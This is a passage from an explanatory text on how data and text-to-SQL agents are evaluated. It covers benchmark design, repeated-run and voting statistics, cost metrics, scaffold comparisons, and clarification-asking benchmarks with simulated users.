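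Failed runs can also return the same wrong answer for different reasons. An agent that stops at step 3 returns Acme, and so does one that sees the refund and ignores it. A developer needs to make the first agent look at more data and the second act on what it finds. According to hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, which summarises a talk by the benchmark researcher Shreya Shankar, agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it after the data had contradicted it.

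Deciding when to stop is a separate skill. Microsoft (2026) reports that its developers tried to keep the agent from answering before it understood the data and from looping unproductively. A final-answer score penalises stopping early only if the answer is wrong, and it doesn't penalise a loop if the agent eventually gets out of it.

Some benchmarks therefore score parts of the run. In *DSABench* (2026), which has 815 tasks, the agent must work out which databases a request needs. The evaluator separately checks its choice of databases, the request it writes for each one, the SQL and the combined outcome. These checks help locate a fault, but ranking agents by them can be unfair if they prescribe one route. For example, an agent that samples three rows at the start finds the refund immediately and doesn't need steps 3 and 4.

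### Spider 2.0 as an agent benchmark

Spider 2.0 now has three settings.

| Setting | Tasks | Database software | What the system delivers | How the evaluator checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 547 | Snowflake | a result table | against a gold table, on the columns that count |
| Lite | 547 | BigQuery (214), Snowflake (198), SQLite (135) | a result table | against a gold table, on the columns that count |
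| DBT | 68 | DuckDB | a working project and the database it builds | against the tables and columns of a gold database |

Lei and colleagues designed Snow and Lite for systems that return one SQL query, but later recommended running their own agent, Spider-Agent, on both. The same questions therefore now test single-shot systems, pipelines and agents. In May 2025, Lei and colleagues replaced the original 632-task agent setting with DBT.

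The tool dbt keeps a company's data transformations as SQL files, called models, that build on each other. In the small company's project, one model might compute revenue per customer and another might pick the top customer from that table. A DBT task supplies a project with missing or faulty models and a database file. The agent reads the project, writes the missing SQL, runs dbt and repeats until everything builds. A successful build isn't enough to pass, because a revenue model that wrongly includes refunds also builds without an error. JetBrains reports tasks with dozens of models and tables of more than 2,500 columns, and others in which the agent should change nothing.

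The first scores were low. In 2024, o1-preview running in Spider-Agent solved 21.36% of the full benchmark, 23.77% of Snow, and 10 of the 78 dbt projects included at the time (12.82%). With GPT-4o, Spider-Agent scored 12.98% on Snow, compared with 2.20% for the single-shot method DAIL-SQL and 1.28% for the pipeline CHESS.

By the end of May 2026, the Snow leaderboard included these entries:

| System | Model named in the entry | Score |
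|---|---|---|
| Native mini | none | 90.31% |
| Ask Data with Relational Knowledge Graph | none | 86.28% |
| Prism Swarm | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.63% |
| ReFoRCE | o3 | 62.89% |
| WindAgent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 61.43% |
| Chat2DB-Agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 38.39% |
| Spider-Agent | Qwen3-Coder | 31.08% |
| Spider-Agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.78% |

Each of these rows is a score for a model plus the scaffold around it. The Spider-Agent rows come closest to a result for the model alone, because they put different models into one simple public scaffold. The top entries are companies' own systems, and several don't name their model, so an outsider can't tell how much of the score comes from the model.

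Claude 4 Sonnet appears with three scaffolds and scores from 25.78% to 61.43%. Some of this difference may come from the evaluator rather than the scaffolds. ReFoRCE with o3 scored 35.83% in earlier publications and 62.89% here, after the evaluation code was repaired in October 2025. Spider-Agent with o1-preview hardly changed, from 23.77% to 23.58%. Either the repair made no difference to Spider-Agent's results or its rows still show old scores. All the rows also depend on gold answers with known errors and out-of-date data.

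Current standings for the other settings are harder to establish. JetBrains' Databao Agent was first on DBT in February 2026, but the company published its rank without a score. In its *Spider-2.0-Lite* ranking, the vendor Interfaze puts its own product first with 52.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 second with 50.6%. *Data Agents* (2026) lists Spider-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet at 27.79% on Lite. The two Claude scores can't be used to measure progress between the models because Interfaze doesn't name a scaffold for Sonnet 5.

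### The Data Agent Benchmark

Each question in Spider 2.0 concerns one database, but companies often spread their data over several. Orders might be in PostgreSQL, for example, and customer reviews in MongoDB, which doesn't use SQL. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, March 2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark to test agents in this setting. It has 54 questions over 12 datasets and four database systems, and every question needs data from at least two databases.

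Ma and colleagues based the difficulties on interviews with customers of PromptQL, a commercial data agent. Since the customers' data was private, the researchers made public datasets messier instead. They changed matching IDs so that a book is `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in another, and they moved facts such as a book's language from separate columns into free text. They computed the gold answers from the original, clean data, so the answers don't depend on a difficult gold query.

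Each agent had four tools, for listing tables, running read-only queries, running Python and returning the answer. A run ended after 100 rounds or one hour, whichever came first. The prompt included the schemas and hints about the altered data, so the scores don't measure how agents would perform without that help.

As with text answers in Spider 2.0, a script checks whether the gold value appears in the agent's reply, so a reply that lists all three customers would pass if the gold answer were Birch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this leniency and accept it because it keeps language models out of the grading.

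They ran every question 50 times with each of five models:

| Model | Average accuracy of one run | Right in at least one of 50 runs | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 69% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 59% | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 51% | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2 | 23% | 56% | $0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 40% | $0.05 |

The accuracy figures are averaged over datasets rather than questions. A dataset with two questions counts as much as one with 13, so a single question can be worth between 0.6 and 4.2 points. PromptQL, running Claude Opus 4.6, later reached 51% in a separate test with five runs per question. The models tested are no longer the strongest, so the results are more useful for analyzing failures than for measuring what agents can do now.

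GPT-5 classified 1,147 runs that had returned wrong answers. It attributed 45% to a faulty implementation, 40% to a wrong plan and 15% to the wrong tables or columns. One wrong plan averaged the ratings of each book and then averaged those averages, when the question asked for the average over all reviews. One faulty implementation searched medical records for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". No agent ever solved a question about patents, which required reading dates written in many different ways. All five agents tried to match the dates with fixed text patterns.

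The exact split is uncertain because people defined the categories by examining only 30 failed runs, all from the book dataset. A wrong plan is also easy to confuse with a wrong implementation. The share of wrong tables may be low partly because the prompt included descriptions and hints.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that agents do worse if they explore too little or too much, but the evidence that too much exploration hurts is thin. Gemini 3 Pro spent 22.7% of its tool calls on exploration and Kimi K2 spent 24.3%, a small difference compared with the 15-point gap between their scores. How an agent explores probably matters more. Kimi K2 inspected tables one at a time, and in one case it queried more than 25 stocks separately when one query would have covered them.

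### Right once or right every time

Agents often take different routes on the same question, so a single run can be lucky or unlucky. Two measures summarise repeated runs. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(at least one of k succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all k succeed) = pᵏ

With p = 0.7 and k = 3, the agent has a 97.3% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times. The 97.3% figure suits an analyst who can recognise a correct answer and discard the others, while a manager who asks the same question every Monday and relies on each answer needs the 34.3% figure.

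Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs of a question, of which c were correct:

at least one of k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Ma and colleagues use the first formula, known as pass@k, and average it over questions. For k = 1 both formulas give c/n, the ordinary success rate. EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* website asks for at least five runs per question and ranks agents by that rate. Five runs would also be enough to report how often an agent succeeds three times out of three.

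An average alone can't predict either measure, because questions differ in difficulty. These two agents have the same average:

| Agent | One try | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% likely to be right on every question | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| always right on 70% of questions, never on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Real agents fall between the two. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 38% chance of solving each question in the Data Agent Benchmark, it would almost certainly have solved every one at least once in 50 runs. It solved only 69% of them at least once, after weighting by dataset. With that scaffold, it solves some questions only in some runs and can't solve others at all.

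### Why voting can repeat the same mistake

In practice, there is no gold answer to identify the correct run, so many systems use majority voting. They run the agent several times, group the runs by result and return the most common result. This works well when wrong runs produce different results, because no single wrong result gets many votes.

*APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of voting on 120 Spider 2.0-Snow questions, with the necessary tables and columns supplied. For each of eight models, it compared the average accuracy of eight attempts with the accuracy of a vote among them. Voting added between 3 and 15 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the attempts were right 52.7% of the time on average and the vote 57.5%, but at least one attempt was right on 79.2% of questions. The vote therefore selected a wrong answer on 26 questions that the agent had answered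 correctly at least once.

Voting helps least when the runs share a mistake, such as a preference for the wrong reading of the question. Suppose the manager wants revenue after refunds, which makes Birch the right answer, but the agent ranks by gross revenue in 70% of its runs and returns Acme. A single run is right 30% of the time, a majority vote of three runs 21.6% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 only 5% of the time. Adding runs makes the answer more consistent but more often wrong. If the agent had instead used the manager's reading in 70% of its runs, a vote among 15 would have been right 95% of the time.

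A vote over results can also combine runs that interpret the question differently. Suppose 45% of runs use gross revenue, 30% use revenue without refunds and 25% use the number of orders. On the original six orders, the last two groups both return Birch, which wins with 55% of the votes even though gross revenue is the most common reading. After order 7 is added, the three groups return different answers and Acme wins with 45%. A system should therefore not treat the share of votes as the probability that it has understood the question.

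Repeated runs don't always help, even on clearer tasks. JetBrains found that running its agent several times and choosing the best output often made it less reliable. It got better results by giving the agent better context and fewer tools.

### Cost and time as part of the score

Eight attempts cost about eight times as much as one, so a score that ignores cost favours whoever spends most. On very large databases a wrong query is expensive as well, since the cloud provider charges for the data it reads. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* proposes three measures for this situation. One multiplies correctness by a penalty for extra columns and a penalty for slowness:

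VES* = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1(Vᵢ, V̂ᵢ) · Pᵢ · (T_gold,ᵢ / T_run,ᵢ)

The indicator is 1 if the result contains everything in the gold result, and Pᵢ is the share of returned columns that belong in the gold result. T_gold is the time the gold query takes, and T_run is the time the whole run takes, including the model's reasoning. Suppose the gold query takes one second and returns "Birch". An agent that takes eight seconds and returns "Birch, 700" scores 1 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 0.0625.

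The Valid Cost-Efficiency Score, or VCES, divides each question's term by the cost of the run. The expected cost per valid query is simpler:

CVQ = C / p

where C is the average cost of a run and p is the share of runs that give a valid result. At one cent per run and p = 0.7, a valid result costs about 1.4 cents. The formula assumes that someone notices each failure and tries again, and that the next try has the same chance. Neither assumption holds for an agent that always picks the wrong reading of "best".

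The paper tested ten models on eight BIRD questions, chosen because nearly all the models could answer them. Four of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Time per run | VES*, relative to the best | Cost per valid query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 6.6 s | 1.00 | $0.0107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 8.4 s | 0.81 | $0.0044 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 12.6 s | 0.51 | $0.0359 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98% | 13.6 s | 0.45 | $0.0047 |

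GPT-4o is the least accurate of the four, but VES* ranks it first. A wrong answer scores 0 however much harm it does, so a fast agent can get a few wrong and still score well. This may suit someone exploring data interactively, but a finance team would do better to set a minimum accuracy first and then compare speed and cost among the systems that reach it.

Some of the delay comes from the scaffold, which has a language model check the query's syntax before running it. This check took 42% to 72% of the total time, depending on the model, even though the scaffold stops the agent after the first query it runs to prevent costly loops.

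Akbaş and colleagues measured the time, tokens and GPU electricity used by four methods running the same open model. Their paper's title is about whether agents are ready to scale, but all four methods follow predetermined steps. The results below are for BEAVER with the correct database tables supplied. The last column is the average time divided by the share of correct answers.

| Method | Correct | Time per question | Time per correct answer |
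|---|---|---|---|
| One call with a fixed example | 11.4% | 17.3 s | 152 s |
| DAIL-SQL, one call with selected examples | 10.5% | 9.3 s | 89 s |
| MAC-SQL, two to five calls | 12.7% | 59 s | 465 s |
| DIN-SQL, four calls | 9.0% | 86 s | 956 s |

MAC-SQL is the most accurate, but it takes about five times as long as DAIL-SQL per correct answer. Without the supplied tables, it took 176 seconds per question.

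Wrong answers cost more than correct ones for every method and by every measure. Retries explain only part of this, since DIN-SQL makes the same four calls whether its answer is right or wrong. The questions a model fails on also tend to involve larger schemas and longer prompts. A vendor that quotes the average cost of its successful runs will therefore understate the average cost of all its runs.

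On the Data Agent Benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro was eight points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but its total cost was 20 times as high. Kimi K2 cost nearly as much as Gemini 3 Pro and was less accurate than GPT-5-mini.

### Separating the scaffold from the model

Developers often build a new agent on a new model, then compare it with an older agent running an older model. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026), for example, compares a system built on Claude Opus 5 with the Data Agent Benchmark's reference agent on Opus 4.6, and acknowledges that the reference model is weaker. The paper also tests Opus 5 in the same scaffold without the proposed method, and only that comparison can show what the method adds.

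Changing one part of an agent at a time can show how much that part affects accuracy. Using the same scaffold, ProSPy, Yang and colleagues scored 60.51% on Snow with Claude Opus 4.5 and 40.77% with DeepSeek V3.2, a difference of about 20 points. In a test on 110 questions, they kept the rest of the scaffold but made it finish the analysis in SQL instead of Python, and accuracy fell by 19 points, about as much as the difference between the two models.

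Cao and colleagues varied both. They ran each model with and without exploration, meaning trial queries that check assumptions about the data before the agent writes its answer. Even without it, the model could repair a query after running it. These are five of the eight models:

| Model | Without exploration | With exploration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 57.5% | 5.8 |
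| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.2% | 57.5% | 18.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.5% | 66.7% | 9.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 67.5% | 16.7 |

The scaffold's contribution depends on the model. Going from GPT-4o without exploration to Claude with it gains 30.8 points. Exploration accounts for 5 of those points if it is added before the model change and 17 if it is added after, leaving 26 or 14 points, respectively, for the model change. Neither split is more correct, so a claim like "half of the gain comes from our agent" is ambiguous unless it specifies the order.

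Across the eight models in Cao and colleagues' study, the correlation between the score without exploration and the gain from exploration is about −0.1. This doesn't support their conclusion that stronger models benefit more, at least as a general rule. Exploration also takes extra model calls and database queries, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

A scaffold can also lower a particular model's score. In the Data Agent Benchmark, 63.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs ended because the model returned an empty tool call, which the scaffold treated as giving up. The same model might have scored higher with a scaffold that prompted it to retry.

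PromptQL's result shows that comparing scaffolds takes a lot of evidence. PromptQL scored 51% and the benchmark's plain agent scored 44%, both using Claude Opus 4.6. PromptQL builds a description of the data in advance, which should help it find the right tables. But across the 12 datasets, the difference ranged from 40 points in PromptQL's favour to 40 points against it, and the standard error of the average difference is about seven points, as large as the gain. The test also wasn't independent, because PromptQL's own developers ran it.

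Even with the same model and questions, two scores aren't comparable if the evaluation script changed between them. Cao and colleagues note that a rival agent, DSR-SQL, scored 35.28% under Spider 2.0's original script and 52.83% under the updated one, using DeepSeek-R1 both times. Their own agent scored 53.03% under the updated script, a lead of one question. Yang and colleagues copied the 35.28% into their comparison table, where DSR-SQL appears to trail ProSPy by 25 points. If they graded ProSPy with the updated script, the gap is about eight points.

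A fair comparison has to hold these conditions equal, or at least report them:

| Condition | What to fix | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | query access, Python, search, prepared descriptions of the data | ProSPy lost 19 points when SQL replaced Python |
| Turns | maximum number of steps, time limit and stopping rule | the Data Agent Benchmark allows 100 rounds, APEX-SQL 40 actions |
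| Attempts | number of runs and how the system chooses between them | voting added 3 to 15 points in APEX-SQL |
| Supplied tables | whether the system receives the tables the gold query uses | MAC-SQL fell from 12.7% to 3.7% on BEAVER without them |
| Budget | tokens or money per question, including failed runs | Gemini 3 Pro cost 20 times as much as GPT-5-mini |
| Evaluator | version of the script and the gold answers | DSR-SQL gained 17.6 points from a new script |

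Lei and colleagues enforce one of these conditions by leaving systems that use gold tables out of the ranking. Their leaderboard doesn't fix the number of attempts or the budget.

The purpose of the evaluation determines how strictly to apply the list. A company choosing between finished products can let each vendor use its own model and tools, as long as they all answer the same questions within the same budget and receive the same company documents. A researcher who claims that a new scaffold improves results needs to run the old and new scaffolds with the same model, and preferably repeat the comparison with several models and run each question several times.

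## Agents that ask the user what was meant

It is fair to use a single gold query when an agent that can't learn from the database what "best" means can ask the manager. The tester chooses one reading of the question, hides it from the agent and gives it to someone who plays the manager. Suppose the hidden reading is revenue after refunds, which makes Birch the correct answer. An agent can earn the point by asking what "best" means and subtracting refunds, so returning Acme without asking is an avoidable mistake.

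An agent that counts orders would still return Birch by luck. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala et al., 2026) therefore gives each ambiguous question two simulated users who mean different things by it, and discards pairs whose gold queries return the same result. An agent that never asks can satisfy only one of the two users, unless it returns the columns for both readings.

### Recorded and live dialogues

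The simplest way to test clarification is with a recorded dialogue, as PRACTIQ does. The system receives the manager's question, a clarifying question that someone else wrote, and the reply, and then writes the query. The test is easy to run and repeat because every system sees the same history, but it can't show whether a system would have asked a question itself.

Sullutrone and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on ambiguous questions under three conditions. The model had to answer at once, could first ask a simulated user up to three questions, or received the intended meaning in advance. The average shares of correct answers were:

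| Databases | Must answer at once | Can ask | Told in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From BIRD | 20.3% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| From Spider | 24.8% | 78.9% | 84.6% |

In these runs, the models were also given the type of ambiguity in each question. When they had to identify it themselves, the scores in the "can ask" column fell to 53.7% and 68.0%, mostly because the models failed to ask for clarification. Once the user had given a relevant reply, their SQL scored on average less than three points lower than when they were given the intended meaning in advance. A recorded dialogue already contains that reply, so testing with one hides the models' main weakness, which is failing to ask.

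The models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable, so they often didn't ask for clarification. After making this mistake, Claude Haiku 5.5 asked in 3.0% of conversations, compared with 59.6% on the same questions when it had the correct category.

### How BIRD-INTERACT builds its tasks

BIRD-INTERACT is a live test with longer tasks. It has a full set of 600 tasks and a lighter set of 300. The lighter set has simpler databases but more ambiguities, an average of 5.16 per task compared with 3.89 in the full set. About two-thirds of the tasks ask for an analysis, and the rest change the database, for example by adding a table.

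Twelve annotators took clear questions with gold queries and made them ambiguous. They replaced precise conditions with vague wording, such as "elderly people" for `age > 80`, and left out details such as the number of decimal places. They also removed entries from the knowledge base supplied with each database. In one task, "urgent care" means ranking objects by a score called AVS, but the annotators deleted the definition of AVS. An agent that learns from the user that urgency means AVS still has to ask how to calculate it.

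Each ambiguity has one prepared clarification, the part of the gold query that resolves it. For example, annotators could turn "Which customer brought in the most revenue last quarter, leaving out refunds?" into the manager's question and keep `SUM(amount)` and `status <> 'refunded'` as the clarifications. They had to make sure that an expert could reconstruct the gold query with the clarifications but couldn't solve the task without them.

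The follow-up request might be "Now list that customer's orders." Some follow-ups use a table that the agent created in the first task.

Each answer is scored with executable tests. For tasks that change the database, the annotators wrote individual scripts that check its new state. For analyses, a standard script removes `DISTINCT` and rounding from both queries before comparing their results. Some of the prepared ambiguities therefore can't affect the score. For example, a question about decimal places uses up part of the agent's budget without changing its result. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong et al., 2026) excluded such ambiguities when it reused the benchmark.

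### Two settings and their budgets

In the first setting, c-Interact, the conversation follows a fixed order. The system receives the schema, the column descriptions and the available knowledge, asks one question at a time and then submits a query. If the query fails, it gets one chance to repair it. With m annotated ambiguities and a patience of λ, the number of clarification turns is

turns = m + λ

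For four ambiguities and the default patience of 3, the system gets 4 + 3 = 7 turns.

In the second setting, a-Interact, a free agent chooses its own actions until it finishes or runs out of budget:

budget = 6 + 2m + 2λ

The same task therefore gives it 6 + 8 + 6 = 20 units, which it can spend as follows:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Look up one column description or one definition | 0.5 |
| Fetch the schema, all column descriptions or all definitions | 1 |
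| Run a query | 1 |
| Ask the user a question | 2 |
| Submit a query | 3 |

An agent could fetch all three kinds of documentation (3 units), ask about each ambiguity (8), run two trial queries (2) and submit (3). That would use 16 units and leave 4 for one trial query and one submission on the follow-up.

These unit values favour asking over guessing. An agent that submits queries for the three readings of "best customer" one after another may use 9 units, while one good question and one submission use 5. Guessing works only because the user reports whether each submission passes the tests. A real manager who is told "Acme" can't say whether that is correct, because they didn't know the answer when they asked.

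The agent also sees how many turns it has left in its budget, so a developer who knows the default patience could program it to infer from 7 turns that the question has four ambiguities. A real conversation wouldn't reveal the number of ambiguities this way.

### Whether the simulated user can replace a person

Having people answer every agent's questions would be slow and expensive, so BIRD-INTERACT simulates the user. An ordinary user simulator is a language model with a single prompt that contains the gold query. If the agent asks for the SQL, the simulator may reveal it.

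Huo and colleagues split the simulator's work into two stages. First, a language model assigns the agent's question to one of three categories:

- A question about a prepared ambiguity, such as "What do you mean by best?", gets the prepared clarification.
- Another reasonable question, such as "Should I include the total?", gets an answer from the relevant part of the gold query.
- An improper question, such as "What SQL should I write?", gets a refusal.

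In the second stage, the model writes a reply that fits the category. To test this design, Huo and colleagues collected 2,100 questions and had a language model judge the simulators' replies. On questions that the simulator should have refused, the failure rates were:

| Model playing the user | Single prompt | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7% | 12.7% |
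| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 2.7% |

The paper's headline drop from 67.4% to 2.7% compares Claude Haiku 4.5's worst result with GPT-4o's best. The improvement is still large for each model separately.

A simulator that refuses improper questions may still behave unlike a person, so Huo and colleagues had human experts play the user for seven systems on 100 tasks. They then compared each system's success rate with the experts to its rate with the simulator. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the correlation between the two rates was 0.84 for the two-stage design and 0.61 for the single prompt.

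With only seven points, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.98 for the first correlation and −0.26 to 0.93 for the second. The two-stage simulator probably ranks systems in roughly the same order as the experts do, but the data don't establish that it does so better than the single prompt. Correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores. If every system scored 20 points higher with the simulator than with people, the correlation would still be 1.

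Reports can also use different simulators. BIRD-INTERACT's *Re-imagining Text-to-SQL Evaluation via Lens of Dynamic Interactions* (2025) names Gemini 2.0 Flash as the simulator for the leaderboard, while *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) uses GPT-4o to test an agent's memory on the full set. Reports should therefore name the simulator's model as well as the agent's when they publish a score.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

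The first results on the full set, from 2025, were low. These are five of the seven models:

| Model | c-Interact, first task | c-Interact, both tasks | a-Interact, first task | a-Interact, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.50% | 8.67% | 29.17% | 17.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.33% | 14.17% | 27.83% | 12.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.00% | 16.33% | 20.33% | 10.33% |
| o3-mini | 24.00% | 15.83% | 19.83% | 8.50% |
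| Qwen-3-Coder | 22.00% | 10.83% | 13.33% | 4.17% |

On first tasks, GPT-5 ranked last of the seven models in the fixed conversation and first as a free agent. As a free agent it could also run trial queries and submit more than once, so its higher score doesn't show that it asked better questions.

Huo and colleagues describe the follow-ups as noticeably harder, but an agent can attempt one only after passing the first task, so the score for completing both would be lower even if follow-ups were no harder. As a free agent, GPT-5 solved 58% of the follow-ups it reached, twice its success rate on first tasks. This doesn't show that follow-ups are easier, because the tasks it reached were probably easier than average.

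GPT-5 did badly in the fixed conversation, but its success rate rose when it wrote the SQL from the clarification history of either Qwen-3-Coder or o3-mini. GPT-5 wrote the SQL each time, so its own conversations must have left out information it could have used. In a sample of 50 failures across the benchmark, over 80% involved ambiguities that the system hadn't fully resolved. Systems asked roughly one question per task, although the average task had about four ambiguities. Some of those ambiguities don't affect the tests, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates how many useful questions the systems missed.

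By 2026, stronger models gained a great deal from asking. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks from the lighter set. It scored 22.8% when it had to answer at once and 74.3% when it could explore the database and ask questions. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2025, because the researchers kept only tasks the agent could solve once it had all the clarifications, and they ended the interaction at the first submission.

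Opus 4.8 would have solved at least 42% of the lighter set even if it had failed every task that the researchers left out, compared with 34% for the best free agent on first tasks in 2025. The same calculation for the full set gives a minimum of only 25%, below GPT-5's 29%. These results are some evidence of progress on the lighter set, but they can't show how much models have improved on the full one.

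### Choosing the most useful question

When questions are limited, the agent should start with the one that will help most. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, generate several candidate queries with probabilities and treat each difference between them as something the system could ask about. They measure the system's uncertainty by its entropy:

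H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the user wants query y. The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in entropy from its answer:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x)

where x is one possible answer and p(x) is its probability.

Suppose the system assigns probabilities of 40% to gross revenue, 35% to revenue without refunds and 25% to number of orders, which gives an entropy of 1.559 bits. The three queries differ in whether they exclude refunded orders and whether they add up amounts or count orders, so the system can ask about either difference.

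If the agent asks whether refunded orders should count, there is a 35% chance that the manager says no, which leaves only one query. If the manager says yes, gross revenue and number of orders remain, with probabilities of about 62% and 38% and an entropy of 0.961 bits. The expected gain is 1.559 − 0.65 × 0.961 = 0.934 bits. Asking "Revenue or number of orders?" gains only 0.811 bits, so the agent should ask about refunds first, although the other question may seem more natural.

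The best question to ask also depends on whether the manager needs a query or just a name. Two of the readings return Birch on the original six orders, so the name is either Acme (40% probability) or Birch (60%).

| Question | Gain about the query | Gain about the name |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or number of orders? | 0.81 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Should refunded orders count? | 0.93 bits | 0.35 bits |
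| Do you mean revenue before refunds? | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Which of these three do you mean? | 1.56 bits | 0.97 bits |

For a single answer, the third question is enough. For a dashboard, the manager should choose among all three readings.

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 290 Spider questions for which the model gave every candidate query a probability below 70%. The system stopped asking once it was confident enough in one query, so the order of its questions could affect the result. Execution accuracy was 76.6% when the system chose questions by expected information gain and 70.1% when it chose them at random. The 70.1% figure may be too high, because the paper's scores by difficulty imply an average of 67.5%. A variant that treated all answers as equally likely scored 73.4%, so the system answered about nine more questions correctly when it used the model's probabilities.

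However, the method depends on those probabilities. If the model gives gross revenue a probability of 95%, the system may never ask the user, even if most managers want refunds left out. Using more models may not help, because they often share the same default. On questions where at least five of the ten models in ABISS leaned towards one reading, 94.0% of the models that leaned either way favoured the same reading.

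*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the alternatives as multiple-choice questions. For a question about drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War, the options include 29 March 1973 and 30 April 1975. Each list has an "Others" option for a free-text answer and an "Abstain" option for multiple-choice questions that aren't relevant. The system adds the answers to the user's question and checks for remaining ambiguities before generating SQL. The multiple-choice format suits people who don't know the database, but the options can steer them towards a meaning they wouldn't have thought of. AmbiSQL is a demonstration with 40 prepared questions, and the paper reports no accuracy figures.

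### Scoring questions and assumptions

An agent that asks about everything can score well and still be tiresome to use. Li and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 how many questions to ask on the lighter set. Its accuracy was 64.9% when told to ask two questions and 88.9% when told to ask ten. In the second case it asked about 9.5 questions per task, of which 4.8 concerned annotated ambiguities, 2.9 were not critical and 1.8 had no available answer. The tasks had only 3.56 annotated ambiguities on average, so some of the useful questions must have been about the same ambiguity. Compared with the two-question condition, each additional correct answer took about 30 more questions.

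Whether a question is needless depends on how likely the agent is to guess correctly. As in the calculation for abstaining, a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs X, but a question now also costs c points of the user's time. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p and the user always gives the right reply, asking pays when

(1 − p)(1 + X) > c

For the manager's question, p is 0.4. With X = 1, asking raises the expected score as long as the penalty for a clarifying question is below 1.2 points. If 95% of users mean the same thing, the penalty must be below 0.1 points. A test should therefore include clear questions as well as ambiguous ones, and report how often the agent asks for clarification on each kind. BIRD-INTERACT's first tasks are all ambiguous, so its budget limits excessive clarifying questions, but these tasks can't show whether an agent avoids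 asking when the user's question is clear.

ABISS includes clear questions and labels each clarification as relevant, technical or irrelevant. A relevant clarification addresses the real ambiguity, while a technical one concerns a secondary detail such as row order. People checked 220 of the simulated user's turns and found that 94.6% of the labels were correct, after weighting the sample to represent all turns.

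Li and colleagues also check whether a correct answer depends on an assumption that the agent didn't ask about. They define grounded success as

GS = 1(the result is correct and the agent asked about every annotated ambiguity)

Claude Opus 4.8 answered 74.3% of tasks in the lighter set correctly. This total consists of grounded successes on 33.9% of tasks and correct answers that left at least one ambiguity unresolved on 40.4%. On another 17.0% of tasks, it left an ambiguity unresolved and gave a wrong answer (a "silent failure").

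The proposed remedy, PlanPool, makes the agent keep a list of questions and prevents it from submitting until it has asked or deliberately dropped each one. On 225 tasks from the full set, PlanPool raised grounded success from 31.6% to 48.0% and the number of questions per task from 2.0 to 3.6. Accuracy stayed at 67.1%. A finance team might want the extra confirmation, but a manager who wants a quick answer might reasonably find the added questions needless.

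An agent can also state its assumption in the answer, such as "Acme, if refunded orders count." If the manager wants refunds left out, this answer is wrong but easy to correct, whereas "Acme" alone could mislead. Execution accuracy and grounded success score both answers the same. A fairer test would show the stated assumption to the user simulator, let the simulator correct it, and count the correction as one more turn. An evaluator would also have to check that the stated assumption matches the SQL, since an agent can claim to have included refunds when its query leaves them out.

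When the results are short, the agent can avoid a question altogether by returning several labelled answers:

- Most revenue before refunds: Acme
- Most revenue after refunds: Birch
- Most orders: Birch

A tester can grade a response that contains several labelled answers against one gold query. The user simulator sees only the labels and picks the one that matches its hidden intention. The evaluator then compares the answer under that label with the gold result. A list of unlabelled names would fail, because the user couldn't choose from it. The score should also include a small penalty for each additional answer, to discourage agents from returning too many.

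### Users who are unsure or wrong

A serious objection to all these tests is that their users know exactly what they want. In BIRD-INTERACT, each injected ambiguity has one prepared clarification, and the simulator has the gold query. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with only a vague goal. Sullutrone and colleagues note that their simulated users never give vague or incorrect clarifications or change their minds. The comparison with human experts doesn't resolve this objection, because it covers only tasks whose meaning the annotators had already fixed.

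For users who sometimes give the wrong reply, the effect is fairly easy to estimate. If a reply is right with probability u, asking pays when

(u − p)(1 + X) > c

For the manager's question, where p is 0.4, asking can be worthwhile even if only 70% of the manager's replies are right. But if 90% of users mean the obvious reading and only 85% of replies are right, asking lowers accuracy. A simulator that always replies correctly therefore exaggerates the value of asking, most of all for questions with an obvious reading.

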